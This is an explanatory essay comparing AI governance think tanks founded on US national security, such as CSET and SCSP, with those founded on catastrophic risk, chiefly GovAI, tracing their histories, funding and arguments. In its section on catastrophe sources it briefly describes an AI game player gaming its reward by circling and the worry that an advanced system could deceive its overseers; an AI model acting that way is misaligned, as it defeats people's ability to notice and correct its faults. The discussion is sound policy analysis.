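# AI Governance Think Tanks Founded on National Security and on Catastrophic Risk

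## Two kinds of AI policy think tank and how they began

AI policy think tanks study how governments and companies should handle artificial intelligence. Like other think tanks, they publish reports, brief officials, testify before legislatures and train people who later take jobs in government. They cannot pass laws or issue orders, so their influence depends on whether decision-makers trust them and find their advice useful.

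Some AI policy think tanks grew out of concern about US national security and technology competition with China, and others out of concern that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The best-known example of the first group is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University in Washington. Its closest counterpart in the second is the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which developed at Yale and Oxford. The philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025) has supported both, and it funded CSET largely out of concern about AI risk.

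GovAI and CSET have similar stated roles. GovAI produces research for decision-makers in government and industry, and runs fellowships to build expertise in the field. Open Philanthropy's grant notice, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, lists the goals CSET set at its launch: to assess technology developments in countries of interest to US policymakers, to write briefings with practical options, and to prepare people for key policy jobs. The two differ in their founding frame, the problem each publicly set out to address. That problem determines whom each organization tries to advise and which questions its staff think worth asking.

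### The two frames

Analysts who take the national-security view treat AI first as a matter of state power, defense and rivalry, above all between the United States and China. A typical question is whether China can make advanced chips. To answer it, an analyst works out which machines a modern chip factory needs, which firms sell them and how much Chinese manufacturers could build without them. The answer directly helps officials decide whether to restrict those sales.

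Helen Toner, who helped found CSET and now runs it, described the center's original questions in a 2025 interview with CSET. They were how AI systems can be both effective and secure in use, how a country can build a workforce with enough AI expertise, what responsible global competition looks like, and how AI changes the security environment. These are questions a government adviser would ask, and CSET mainly advises the U.S. government.

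In the catastrophic-risk frame, AI is first a possible cause of harm on a civilizational scale, whoever builds it. The most extreme case is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. A typical question is how a race to build AI could end in disaster. One possible answer is that several developers each fear coming second. Because safety testing takes time, each does a little less of it than it would have alone, and eventually one releases a powerful system that nobody has properly checked.

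Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who founded GovAI, put this worry under the heading "Corner-Cutting" in slides for NIPS, a machine-learning conference. He quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, who had warned in January 2017 of a "harmful race to the finish" in which safety suffers. Hassabis expected the problem to be especially hard among national governments, but the argument applies to any competitors. An American company can cut corners as easily as a Chinese one, so people who start from this worry tend to address AI companies and several governments at once.

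The frame also depends on a forecast. Dafoe (2018) reports in the abstract of *AI Governance*, GovAI's founding research agenda, that experts expect superhuman capabilities in strategic domains within the coming decades. A reader who rejects that forecast will find much of the early agenda premature. The chip question does not depend on this forecast, because chips already matter to armies and economies.

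Both kinds of think tank can study the same topics, but for different purposes. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe may want to know whether China can make advanced chips, because the answer affects how many developers are in the race and how close together they are. A defense analyst also has good reason to study races that end badly. For the defense analyst, evidence that China has fallen far behind is good news about American power. For the researcher worried about catastrophe, it might mean that American developers have time to slow down and test, or it might mean very little if the main danger comes from the leading developer.

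### GovAI: from a Yale research group to an independent nonprofit

GovAI began in 2016 as the Global Politics of AI Research Group, which Dafoe set up at Yale while he was an assistant professor there. Open Philanthropy recommended two gifts to Yale, totaling $299,320, for his research on the global politics of advanced AI. The money was for two full-time research assistants, travel and conferences, and Dafoe's costs during a year spent partly at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Existential risk was one of the central subjects at the institute, which was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's research institute.

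An Oxford-based Governance of AI Program followed in 2017. In 2018 the group renamed itself the Center for the Governance of AI (later spelled "Centre"), but it remained part of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. Dafoe wrote in *GovAI Annual Report 2018* that the new name was partly a way of "signalling our growth". The group then had five full-time researchers, some project managers' time and a network of affiliates. Dafoe named Open Philanthropy, the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute among its funders. The report also mentions an Open Philanthropy award of £13.3 million, but that went to the institute as a whole.

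Dafoe opened the report by calling AI governance "the most important global issue of the coming decades" and a highly neglected one. Few traditional security think tanks would have ranked it that highly in 2018.

GovAI's documents give two founding dates. Its website dates the founding to 2016, at Yale, and its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) also puts it ten years back. The 2021 announcement *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* dates it to 2018, as part of the Future of Humanity Institute, and a footnote lists the Yale group of 2016 and the Oxford program of 2017 as predecessors. The earlier date counts from the first research group and the later one from the named center. In 2021 the staff were explaining why an Oxford center was leaving Oxford, so it was natural to start with the center. Now that GovAI no longer belongs to either university, it has more reason to count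 from the original group. The 2016 date makes GovAI about three years older than CSET, although for the first of those years it was little more than a professor with research assistants.

GovAI left Oxford because of a job offer Dafoe received in 2021 for a senior post at DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. The university would not allow Dafoe to hold both positions, and GovAI's status as an Oxford research center depended on a dual appointment. GovAI's leaders had already been considering a nonprofit to support the "longtermist" AI governance community, people who give great weight to how present choices affect the far future. They expected a nonprofit to have much lower administrative overhead, and most members of their network already worked outside Oxford.

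Under the original plan, Dafoe was to stay on as co-leader. A commenter on the announcement objected that a DeepMind employee would be helping to run an organization that studied the regulation of AI companies. GovAI's representative replied that it would keep studying regulation, that people with a clear conflict would step back from the decision concerned, and that no one sector would hold a majority on the board. By the end of the year the plan had changed somewhat, with Ben Garfinkel, who had been with the group for five years, as Acting Director and Dafoe as President. In a review of 2021, Garfinkel reported that GovAI had raised $3.8 million for the coming years. He later became Director. GovAI is now an American nonprofit with a British subsidiary and offices in Washington and London.

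Its early budgets were modest. By July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*, an entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Open Philanthropy had given GovAI just under $3 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had put in a little more than $600,000, and Effective Altruism Funds some $170,000. (Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.)

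### CSET: a large center from the first day

CSET launched with a grant from Open Philanthropy of $55 million over five years, more than 180 times the two gifts to Yale. Open Philanthropy dated the grant to January 2019, and Muehlhauser (2019) announced it on 28 February in a short notice for the funder, *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*. The grant made CSET the largest center in the United States devoted to AI and policy before it had published anything (Georgetown University, *Largest US Center on Artificial Intelligence and Policy Comes to Georgetown*).

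Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service, which has long sent graduates into diplomacy and security work, hosted the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence community, from 2015 to 2018. He also sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created in 2018 to advise on AI and defense. At CSET's launch, Matheny argued that the center was needed because officials wanted far more analysis of AI than anyone was producing. According to EA Forum's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, CSET planned to focus for its first two years on AI and security, particularly national competitiveness and flows of talent and knowledge.

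In November 2019 the Hewlett Foundation awarded a further $2 million over two years for a program on AI and cybersecurity, according to its *Georgetown University*. Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million over three years that August. Open Philanthropy's three grants total $101.92 million. CSET put the August increase at $42 million and the total at more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. By either count, CSET received far more than GovAI, even allowing for the share of Oxford's money that reached GovAI through its host institute.

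Matheny left CSET in March 2021, when President Biden appointed him to a White House post that combined duties at the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Nextgov's *Biden's Latest Tech Appointments* (2021). Dewey Murdick, CSET's director of data science and another former IARPA official, took over on an interim basis, according to FedScoop, and was director by August. In 2019 Open Philanthropy had written that Matheny's leadership was a substantial part of the case for funding the center, and that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. It still made the $38.92 million grant five months after his departure.

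Murdick led CSET until September 2025. Toner took over as Interim Executive Director on 2 September (CSET, 2025), and CSET's *Our Team* now lists Toner as Executive Director. Toner has worked with both organizations. Before joining CSET, Toner worked at Open Philanthropy and then lived in Beijing, studying the Chinese AI industry as a research affiliate of GovAI. In 2021, while on CSET's staff, Toner also joined GovAI's new advisory board.

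### Other organizations on the same map

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that former officials founded in 2007, is close to the national-security type. It has research programs on AI and the future of war and on competition between the United States and China. The Special Competitive Studies Project is closer still. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt set it up in 2021 to continue the work of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. RAND also has its origins in national security, having grown out of a research project for the US Air Force in the 1940s, but it has done a good deal of work on catastrophic AI risk since Jason Matheny became its president in 2022.

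On the catastrophic-risk side, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy works on AI standards, international governance and compute governance (steering AI development through the chips and data centers it needs). In 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended about $11.5 million for it over two years, according to the grant text in Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. The Institute for Law and AI, which applies legal research to the risks of advanced AI, began as the Legal Priorities Project, a group of legal scholars with longtermist interests.

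These placements are rough, since most organizations fall somewhere between the two frames. CNAS published *Technology Roulette*, in which Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, warned that technological superiority is not the same as security because it does not prevent accidents. GovAI's best-known output of 2018 included Jeffrey Ding's report on China's AI strategy, a subject that would also have suited CSET. In 2019, CSET's program on AI and cybersecurity had accident risk among its four opening topics.

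National security and catastrophic risk are now more plainly mixed in the think tanks' work. GovAI lists military uses of AI among its research areas. The 2026 priorities in CSET's *Letter from the Director* (2026) include both the American and Chinese technology sectors and the security and governance of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A think tank's founding focus also doesn't determine what each of its researchers believes. CSET takes no institutional position, as Toner explained in the 2025 interview, and its researchers can disagree even on the most heated questions, so an analyst there can worry more about an AI accident than about China.

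## The case for starting from national security

People who begin with national security usually argue on practical grounds that AI is changing the balance of power between countries, so officials already have to make decisions about it, often without good technical advice. They conclude that a think tank that wants better decisions should begin with officials' questions, because officials use advice when it answers a question they are asking.

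Many of the same people also believe that it matters which countries lead in AI. A think tank can act on the practical argument without sharing this belief. CSET relies mostly on the practical argument, while the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) relies on both.

### How AI could change the balance of power

The argument for starting from national security holds even without robot armies. Helen Toner compared AI with electricity in *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (2019), a podcast interview published by Wiblin and Harris. Electricity changed how armies communicated, moved and supplied themselves, which mattered more than any electric weapon. Toner expected AI to spread through armed forces in the same way, and thought that how the Department of Defense stored and shared its data would probably matter more than its autonomous weapons.

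Jason Matheny divided the security problem into measurable parts. In Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, from the time of the launch, he asked how the United States compared with other countries in AI capabilities, skilled workers, data and computing hardware. He also wanted to know about AI in rivals' weapons so that the country could prepare countermeasures. He called the AI of the day brittle and easy to fool. A government still needs to know about a rival's brittle systems, since they might fail during a crisis.

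Military use of AI has since become much less speculative. By 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with seven large technology companies to bring AI into its classified systems, according to CSET.

### The shortage of advice

Matheny had experienced the shortage in government. He had to decide which technologies the country should develop, which it should expect from others, and which needed safeguards. He usually had less data and analysis than he wanted, sometimes because there was no time, sometimes because he could not reach the right expert, and sometimes because technologists and analysts worked too far apart. A think tank can help with all of this by doing the research before the deadline and putting an engineer and a China specialist in the same office.

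CSET's first months give some support to Matheny's claim that demand for analysis had outgrown supply, though the claim was also an argument for his own new center. In June 2019 Toner testified before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress had set up to look for risks in dealing with China. The commissioners sent questions in advance, and Toner found that CSET's researchers had already drafted reports on much the same topics.

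The demand seems to have lasted. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, an interview from soon after the change of director, Toner described steady demand from specialists inside government, who care about details even when the public argument about AI is poor. Other think tanks apparently see the same demand. Toner pointed to RAND's large program on emerging technology and to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, which now does more of the translation and data work that CSET began with.

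### Answering the question that officials ask

Toner's favorite example is CSET's work on outbound investment, meaning American money that goes into foreign companies. When the Biden administration was considering controls on it, CSET's analysts asked how officials would implement the controls, what data the government had on these investments and what data it still needed. Officials planning the controls had to answer those questions anyway, so a paper on whether controls are a good idea in principle would have been less useful to them, even if its arguments were better.

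Short explainers can help too. One agency was choosing between terms such as "generative AI" and "foundation model" for an influential policy document, and its staff told CSET that an explainer had directly influenced the policy.

These success stories come from CSET itself, and they show that officials used its advice, but not that the policies were good. Toner defends the work by arguing that people who don't know the facts will try things that backfire, whatever their aims. That is probably true, but an analyst does little good by helping officials carry out a bad policy efficiently.

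### What if officials ask the wrong questions?

When Open Philanthropy first funded CSET, its staff said they shared Danzig's view that security officials often focused too much on technological superiority. The staff worried more about accidents and arms-race dynamics, including the pressure on a country to use a weapon before an enemy can destroy it. They thought a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make those dangers much worse. If they were right, a think tank that takes its questions from officials may help those officials carry out a mistaken policy more effectively.

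Some critics who do want the West to win make a similar complaint. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* contrasts a Western focus on innovation with China's success in deploying AI in factories, ports, power grids and hospitals, where China may already be years ahead. If that is correct, asking who has the best model is a poor way to judge the race, even for someone who cares only about national power.

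CSET's staff can reply that an adviser is free to answer a question and correct it at the same time. Toner tried to do this at the 2019 hearing. Parts of the government, Toner thought, pictured AI as something like a rocket, which a country can keep inside its borders. But AI researchers shared almost all their advances freely online. Limits on foreign researchers, or export controls on AI research, would mostly drive the best people abroad and leave the United States less able to develop the technology. Toner's test was to replace "AI" with "advanced statistics" and see whether the sentence still made sense. A plan to keep advanced statistics out of China sounds hopeless. (The argument was about research and software. Chips are physical goods, and a government can control them more easily.)

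This kind of correction works best on subjects close to the original question. Commissioners who ask about China's AI can learn that they have misunderstood how software spreads. They are less likely to learn about a danger that nobody in government has raised, so CSET's researchers have to raise such subjects themselves. Matheny's opening research plan covered how competing nations could avoid technological accidents and strategic miscalculation. In the summer of 2025, CSET held a closed workshop on automating AI research and development, meaning the use of AI systems to help build better ones. CSET described the topic as increasingly central among AI insiders but largely absent from policy conversations.

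Even so, CSET came to this subject fairly late. Toner told ChinaTalk that most of the team did not share the AI safety community's expectation of human-level AI soon, and that CSET was only then hiring someone to work on frontier AI. Toner thought the topic now suited CSET's methods better, because researchers could study existing systems and extrapolate from them. This standard of evidence is sensible, but it will tend to make a center like CSET slow to address dangers that are hard to measure before they arrive.

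### Does it matter who leads?

Ylli Bajraktari, who runs SCSP, described American leadership in AI to a Senate forum in terms of "innovation power", the ability to invent, adopt and integrate new technologies. *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari* presents that leadership as a way to strengthen defense and the economy and to maintain democracy over autocratic rule.

Dmitri Alperovitch, who founded the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told a congressional hearing that whoever fields the best models on the best infrastructure will likely win "the 21st century", according to the American Enterprise Institute. Some AI companies also think it matters who leads. Anthropic has described two scenarios for 2028, one in which democracies have a commanding lead and one in which the Chinese Communist Party is close behind, and it wants tighter controls on chips to bring about the first.

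A person can accept either this claim or the practical argument without accepting the other. The Stimson Center's analysts want the West to win but think it is competing for the wrong goal, so they would not base the agenda on officials' current questions. Someone who fears that a laboratory in any country could cause an AI disaster might care little about who is ahead but still start with officials' questions, because officials will read the answers.

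The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* objects to Alperovitch's version on the obvious ground that AI has no finish line. Competitors copy each other's advances, and even the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. Toner had made the related point in 2019 that it would be odd to ask which country will "get" electricity first, because what matters is who uses it widely and well.

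Even if no country can win the AI race for good, a lead can still matter. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Toner, suggested that early electrification may have helped rich countries with their colonial ambitions by making them richer. Similarly, a country with better AI for ten years might be wealthier and better armed during those years, even if its rivals caught up later. The national-security case depends only on this weaker claim, not on whether an American lead would also make a catastrophe less likely.

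### The Special Competitive Studies Project

SCSP is the clearest case of a think tank built around competition. Its founder, Eric Schmidt, had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Bajraktari had been its executive director. In 2021 the commissioners warned that the United States was not ready for China's progress. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that they asked for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, more federal research money and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Bajraktari says Congress passed many of the commission's recommendations into law.

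The commission closed at the beginning of October 2021, and Schmidt announced SCSP within days. The team that had written the commission's 756-page report carried on with his backing, as Miller reported in *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges* (2021). In SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021), Schmidt said that serving on the commission and, earlier, on a Pentagon advisory board had convinced him that the country must "think, organize and compete" in new ways. He modeled SCSP on a Cold War precedent, the Special Studies Project, which Nelson Rockefeller launched in 1956 under Henry Kissinger to work out a national strategy. Kissinger himself urged Schmidt and Bajraktari to repeat the project.

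SCSP's stated aim, in *What We Do*, is to make sure that America can "win the techno-economic competition" between now and 2030. CSET's mission is to inform high-stakes decisions with evidence. Its staff want to be trusted advisers to the national security community, but their mission does not commit them to a particular outcome. If a researcher found that the United States loses very little when Chinese AI companies catch up, the finding would be an ordinary, if controversial, publication for CSET, but it would undermine SCSP's reason for existing.

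SCSP also addresses safety. Bajraktari told the senators that regulators should concentrate on the uses of AI with the greatest consequences for society, good or bad. But he also presented good governance as a competitive advantage for the countries that achieve it.

By October 2026 Bajraktari was describing the race as "neck and neck". He spoke at a Harvard forum with Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, who put the American lead at about six months. The Asia Society estimates two to three months. In The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026), Bajraktari accuses China of taking technologies from others, building them at home and selling them cheaply around the world, as with drones and solar panels. He thinks China's open-weight models, which anyone can download, fit the pattern. He wants America and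 its allies to respond by building a common "technology stack", or base of technology, for the AI era.

### Does talk of a race feed the race?

If each government believes that the other is racing, each will hurry, and the hurry will look like proof. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, makes this argument at length. Its main targets are technology companies that want contracts or lighter regulation, but it also lists SCSP, CSET and RAND among the groups that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. (Coefficient Giving, CSET's early backer, is also Transformer's main funder.)

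Transformer's evidence is partly about China, where the government's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, concentrates on spreading AI through industry and does not mention human-level AI or superintelligence. Beijing also has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a state project to build such systems would require. There is also some evidence of harm. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the White House published its 2025 AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting there complained that the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

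Toner replies that the competition "was never about AI". Around 2017, people in the field gave technical reasons why AI was not a race. Security officials dismissed these objections because they had already made rivalry with China their organizing principle, and AI was one small part of it. Refusing to discuss the rivalry would not have allowed a think tank to end it.

This is a good answer to the claim that think tanks started the rivalry, but a weaker one to the charge that they helped make AI a focus of it. Toner concedes that American AI companies now use the China story to justify everything from faster data center permits to avoiding regulation. The charge fits SCSP better than CSET, because SCSP campaigns for the US to win, while Toner, at CSET, was telling interviewers in 2019 that talk of AI weapons was premature.

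But China has its own reasons for moving fast. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, SCSP's Channing Lee (2026) argues that Chinese leaders worry mainly that AI could weaken the party's control over information and society, and that they also want companies and citizens to adopt it quickly. Some people in China do worry about losing control of advanced AI, but they have much less authority than the security and industrial ministries. If Lee is right, softer language in Washington would not have made China cautious.

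The rivalry has not prevented all cooperation. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of superintelligence and to open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow down. Sullivan told the Harvard audience that China was not ready for an agreement on the pace of frontier AI, but the two countries would eventually have to negotiate. He shared the worry about corner-cutting and said avoiding a race to the bottom on safety was perhaps the most important race.

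## The case for starting from catastrophic risk

Dafoe begins his 2018 research agenda by asking the reader to imagine an AI laboratory whose researchers think that, with a big push, they could probably develop new superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months. Their systems might outdo people at detecting lies, attacking computer networks, planning strategy, persuasion, science, or even AI research. The researchers cannot tell which of these abilities will come first or how hard it will be to build the systems safely.

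This laboratory and several governments would need advice quickly, and Dafoe wants their advisers to have done most of their thinking in advance. No official in 2018 had to make a decision about such a laboratory, so a think tank that took its questions from officials would probably not have studied it.

### Four sources of catastrophe

Dafoe lists four ways in which advanced AI could lead to catastrophe, and AI systems with the wrong goals are only one of them.

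Dafoe calls one danger "robust totalitarianism", a dictatorship that its subjects can no longer overthrow. A government could use sensors, lie detection and automated analysis of people's contacts to find opponents before they organize. Autonomous weapons would make revolt harder still, because they would fire when ordered. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, that many authoritarian governments fell because soldiers would not fire on citizens.

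AI could also lead to war between great powers. Nuclear deterrence works because each side can strike back after an attack, mainly with submarines and mobile missile launchers that are hard to find. AI software that combines satellite images with data from undersea sensors might find most of them. A government that expected to lose its missiles would be tempted to use them early in a crisis, even if it did not want to start a war.

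Misaligned AI is the danger most people associate with this field. Researchers might build broadly superhuman systems whose goals do not fully match human values, and the worst result would be extinction. Dafoe gives a harmless example from a boat-racing game, in which an AI player earned its reward by driving in circles. People can notice and fix a mistake like that, but they might not be able to if the system understood its overseers and could deceive them. Racing to build such systems adds to the danger because safety work takes time, a conclusion that both Dafoe's informal argument and formal models support.

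The last danger is value erosion, in which competition pushes people to give up something they value, such as privacy or equality, whenever doing so gives them an advantage. This can happen without an accident or anyone intending harm. In a 2022 handbook chapter, Dafoe gave the example of Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, whose notes for an appearance before Congress included the argument that breaking up his company would strengthen Chinese ones.

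One objection is that people have become richer and freer through two centuries of fierce competition. Dafoe replies that industrial countries needed educated and cooperative workers, so treating people well also made a country strong. If AI replaces most human labor, governments may lose that reason to treat people well.

### From the risks to a research program

Dafoe's premises are that the stakes are extreme, that the harm would fall mostly on people who had no say in the decision, and that hardly anyone is working on the problem. If all three are true, early research should be unusually valuable.

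To show that the stakes are high, Dafoe cites a survey of AI researchers. The median respondent gave about a 10% chance that AI would be better than people at every task within a decade, and a 25% chance within two. Most gave at least a 5% chance that superhuman AI would turn out extremely badly (for example, human extinction). Multiplying 25% by 5% gives about a 1 in 80 chance that such AI arrives within twenty years and ends in disaster. Dafoe does not make this calculation, and he warns that AI researchers are not experts at forecasting. But even if the true figure were ten times smaller, it would be worth paying some people to study the problem.

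The second premise, drawn from economics, is that the risk of an AI catastrophe is a negative externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who cause it, as with pollution. A company that releases a dangerous AI system keeps the profit if all goes well, but the whole world shares the harm if it doesn't. Competition can make cars safer because buyers ride in them. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be the company's customers, and many would live in other countries or not have been born yet.

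Governments often regulate externalities at home, but with AI risk each government is in much the same position as the company. A country that slows down its AI industry bears all the losses, while the rest of the world gets most of the added safety. Later generations cannot vote for a more careful policy. Dafoe therefore thinks the missing institutions are largely international.

Developers have some reason to be careful, since human extinction would kill them too. But Dafoe argued in 2022 that organizations may come to see their own conduct as safer than their rivals'. Each developer could then conclude that the responsible thing to do is to build advanced AI first.

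The premise about neglect was easy to defend in 2018, when Dafoe's center had almost a dozen people. The first researchers on a subject can usually find more than those who join a crowded field. Starting early also has a political advantage, because companies and countries might agree to share the gains from advanced AI while nobody knows who will profit most. The eventual winner would have much less reason to agree. But people sometimes neglect a problem because they cannot make progress on it, so Dafoe also tells researchers to look for questions they have some hope of answering.

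Dafoe sorts these questions into three clusters and compares them to planning a new city. The "technical landscape" includes what AI systems will be able to do, when, and how hard it will be to make them safe, much as a city planner needs to know the strength and cost of steel. "AI politics" covers what companies, governments and the public want and how they might end up harming each other, as a city's builders and residents can. "Ideal governance" covers the institutions people would build if they could cooperate, which correspond to the city's master plan. Dafoe calls this cluster the least developed of the three.

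The clusters depend on each other. For example, a political scientist needs engineers to estimate the cost of making a system safe before deciding how ambitious a treaty must be. If safety adds 1 to 10% to the system's cost, companies can probably manage with modest regulation. If it more than doubles the cost, a careful company will have great trouble keeping up with a careless one, and perhaps only a binding agreement among competitors would help.

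### Written for people who already cared

Dafoe explains in his preface that he stresses extreme risks because he is writing for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who already prioritize them, "such as many in the Effective Altruism community". The movement took shape around 2010, in good part at Oxford, among people who compared charities by how much good each donation would do. Many of them later concluded that preventing human extinction would do the most good, because it would protect everyone who might live in the future. Effective altruists commonly choose causes that are important, tractable and neglected, and Dafoe recommends the same tests for choosing research questions.

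He adds that he does not necessarily think catastrophe is likely, or that the extreme risks matter most. He also gives two reasons that do not depend on his audience, which are that risks often need attention sooner than opportunities do and that markets are less likely to deal with them. Still, he mostly takes his readers' priorities as given, so the agenda does little to persuade an official who thinks a government should deal with probable harms before improbable disasters.

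### Rivalry as a cause of danger

Dafoe studied great-power politics before he worked on AI, and rivalry between states is central to his agenda. He thanks Danzig, the former Navy Secretary who warned against equating superiority with security. He presented an early version of the agenda at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) in January 2018. According to the talk's abstract (CISAC, *Governing the AI Revolution*, 2018), he wanted to know how countries could overcome the forces pushing them into conflict, particularly an international arms race.

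The Special Competitive Studies Project also starts from the race, but it wants the United States to win, while Dafoe wants to prevent or end it. He thinks an international agency that sets safety standards is almost certainly feasible, and he considers more powerful agencies that would also check compliance or enforce the rules. The most ambitious version would control the technology itself, as American planners proposed for atomic energy in 1946. By 2022 he expected AI to be harder to control than nuclear weapons, because it has far more peaceful uses, is spread among many more countries and companies, and is harder to inspect.

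Rivalry can make even competent and well-meaning people take risks. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe how an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared a jerky ride would look bad next to competitors' cars and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. More skillful engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

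Armies can face this pressure too. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote the American defense official Bob Work, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and the weapons' speed gave them an advantage. If the adversaries reason the same way, both sides could end up with weapons that neither wanted. Domestic regulators can change the rules for every company at once, but no one has that authority over the great powers.

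Dafoe was also wary of talking about a race, because such talk could help start one. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and newspapers and security experts took notice. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that Putin seems to have made the remark off the cuff while commenting on children's science projects, and that he had added that Russia would share its AI with the world.

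### Why Dafoe looked beyond superintelligence

By 2020 Dafoe thought people worried about existential risk were often too attached to one picture of the future, in which a single superintelligent system far surpasses everyone. He added two others. In one, many different AI systems coexist, some of them more like services or companies than minds. In the other, AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, a comparison Toner also made.

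How a think tank pictures the risk affects what it should do. Someone who expects a single superintelligence soon should concentrate on technical safety and on the few laboratories that might build it. If the danger is spread across an economy full of AI, specialists in nuclear weapons, labor markets and surveillance can all contribute. They may never work on extinction directly, but they can reduce the conditions that make it more likely. Dafoe compared this to preventing cancer, where policies against smoking can do more good than investment in chemotherapy.

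Dafoe also explained how such research was meant to help when nobody could predict the details. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early that the world would need to control them. But when governments tried to negotiate that control in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on spies, personalities and technical facts that no one could have planned for decades earlier. Dafoe concluded that a detailed plan for controlling AI would almost certainly fail too, but that people who had tried to write one would be better prepared.

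He guessed that about 80% of the value of AI governance research came from things other than the published answers, such as the researchers' expertise, contacts and standing with decision-makers. That would explain why a center might pay people to study a treaty that no government wants yet. It would also make the center hard to evaluate, because its staff could defend almost any useless paper by saying that the author learned a lot.

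### Is the danger too speculative?

The most common objection is that the argument depends on machines that did not exist in 2018 and might never exist. Dafoe's simplest reply is that a sensible government spreads its efforts over several risks, and should spend something on a large one it cannot rule out. This reply justifies some research, but it does not establish how much, or why anyone should build an organization around the risk.

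His better reply to people who doubted the forecasts was that even if AI research stopped in 2018, governments and companies could do extreme damage by applying existing methods more widely. He mentioned mass unemployment, a few companies dominating the world economy, universal surveillance, and the threat to missile submarines. Someone can take all of these risks seriously without believing in superintelligence. But a conventional security center could study most of them, so this reply is a weaker argument for a different kind of think tank.

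Dafoe also warned against assuming that slow progress would stay slow. Until mid-2015, AI programs could barely play the Atari game Frostbite, and a forecaster who extended the trend might have expected human-level play between 2050 and 2100. Programs reached that level by the end of 2015. One game is limited evidence, but it shows that even a careful extrapolation can be wrong by decades.

In 2022 Dafoe gave the example of some military analysts of the late 1920s, who believed that unstoppable bombers carrying poison gas would soon change war completely. They were wrong about the date and the weapon, but he thinks they correctly foresaw the strategic logic of the nuclear age. This is a fair defense of thinking about future weapons, though a government that followed the analysts' advice closely would have prepared for the wrong one.

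This difference comes from a disagreement about method. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that researchers should look for answers where they are likely to be, rather than where it is easiest to look. CSET's researchers prefer subjects they can measure, which are easier to study and make them less likely to be badly wrong.

### What about the harm AI already does?

Other critics accept that future AI could be dangerous but object that focusing on it draws attention from people whom AI is hurting now. Dafoe answered in 2022 that work on present and future harms overlaps a good deal, and that the field should look for solutions to present problems that also help with extreme ones. A regulator who learns to inspect a company's algorithms for bias, for instance, may be better prepared to inspect more dangerous systems later.

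This is true, but the two groups would still choose different projects. In the 2018 agenda, Dafoe mentions that Google's software labeled pictures of black people as gorillas, and that the company solved this by removing the label. He worries that such a patch would not work for more advanced systems. Someone who started from present harms would ask first about the people in the pictures. A center founded on catastrophic risk will tend to study the limits of the patch when time and money are short.

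### Was any of this useful to officials?

According to CISAC's abstract, leaders of governments and companies were already asking for policy guidance in 2018. The agenda gave them very little they could use for immediate decisions. Its more than fifty pages consist mostly of questions, and Dafoe tells readers not to expect strong advice even about which questions to study first.

Many people in the field deliberately held back from recommending specific policies. They thought it was too early, because laws are hard to reverse and an arms race is easier to start than to stop. This was reasonable given how little anyone knew about advanced AI, but it also meant that security specialists could shape the first AI policies with less competition.

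Working so far from government creates a further problem. Much of AI governance depends on how ministries, armies and companies behave, and clever outsiders often have theories about such organizations that an experienced insider could quickly refute. Dafoe seems to have understood this, since he wanted to recruit political scientists and historians and thought researchers needed close contact with the people they studied. But in 2018 his center had much less of that contact than a group of former officials in Washington would have.

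### The forecasts since 2018

Dafoe's political forecasts have held up well. He thought governments might come to treat AI as a matter of national security, and by 2022 he could point to American pressure to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. By 2026 the Pentagon was bringing commercial AI into its classified systems. Dafoe also feared that leaders would see themselves as in a race, as many in Washington now do.

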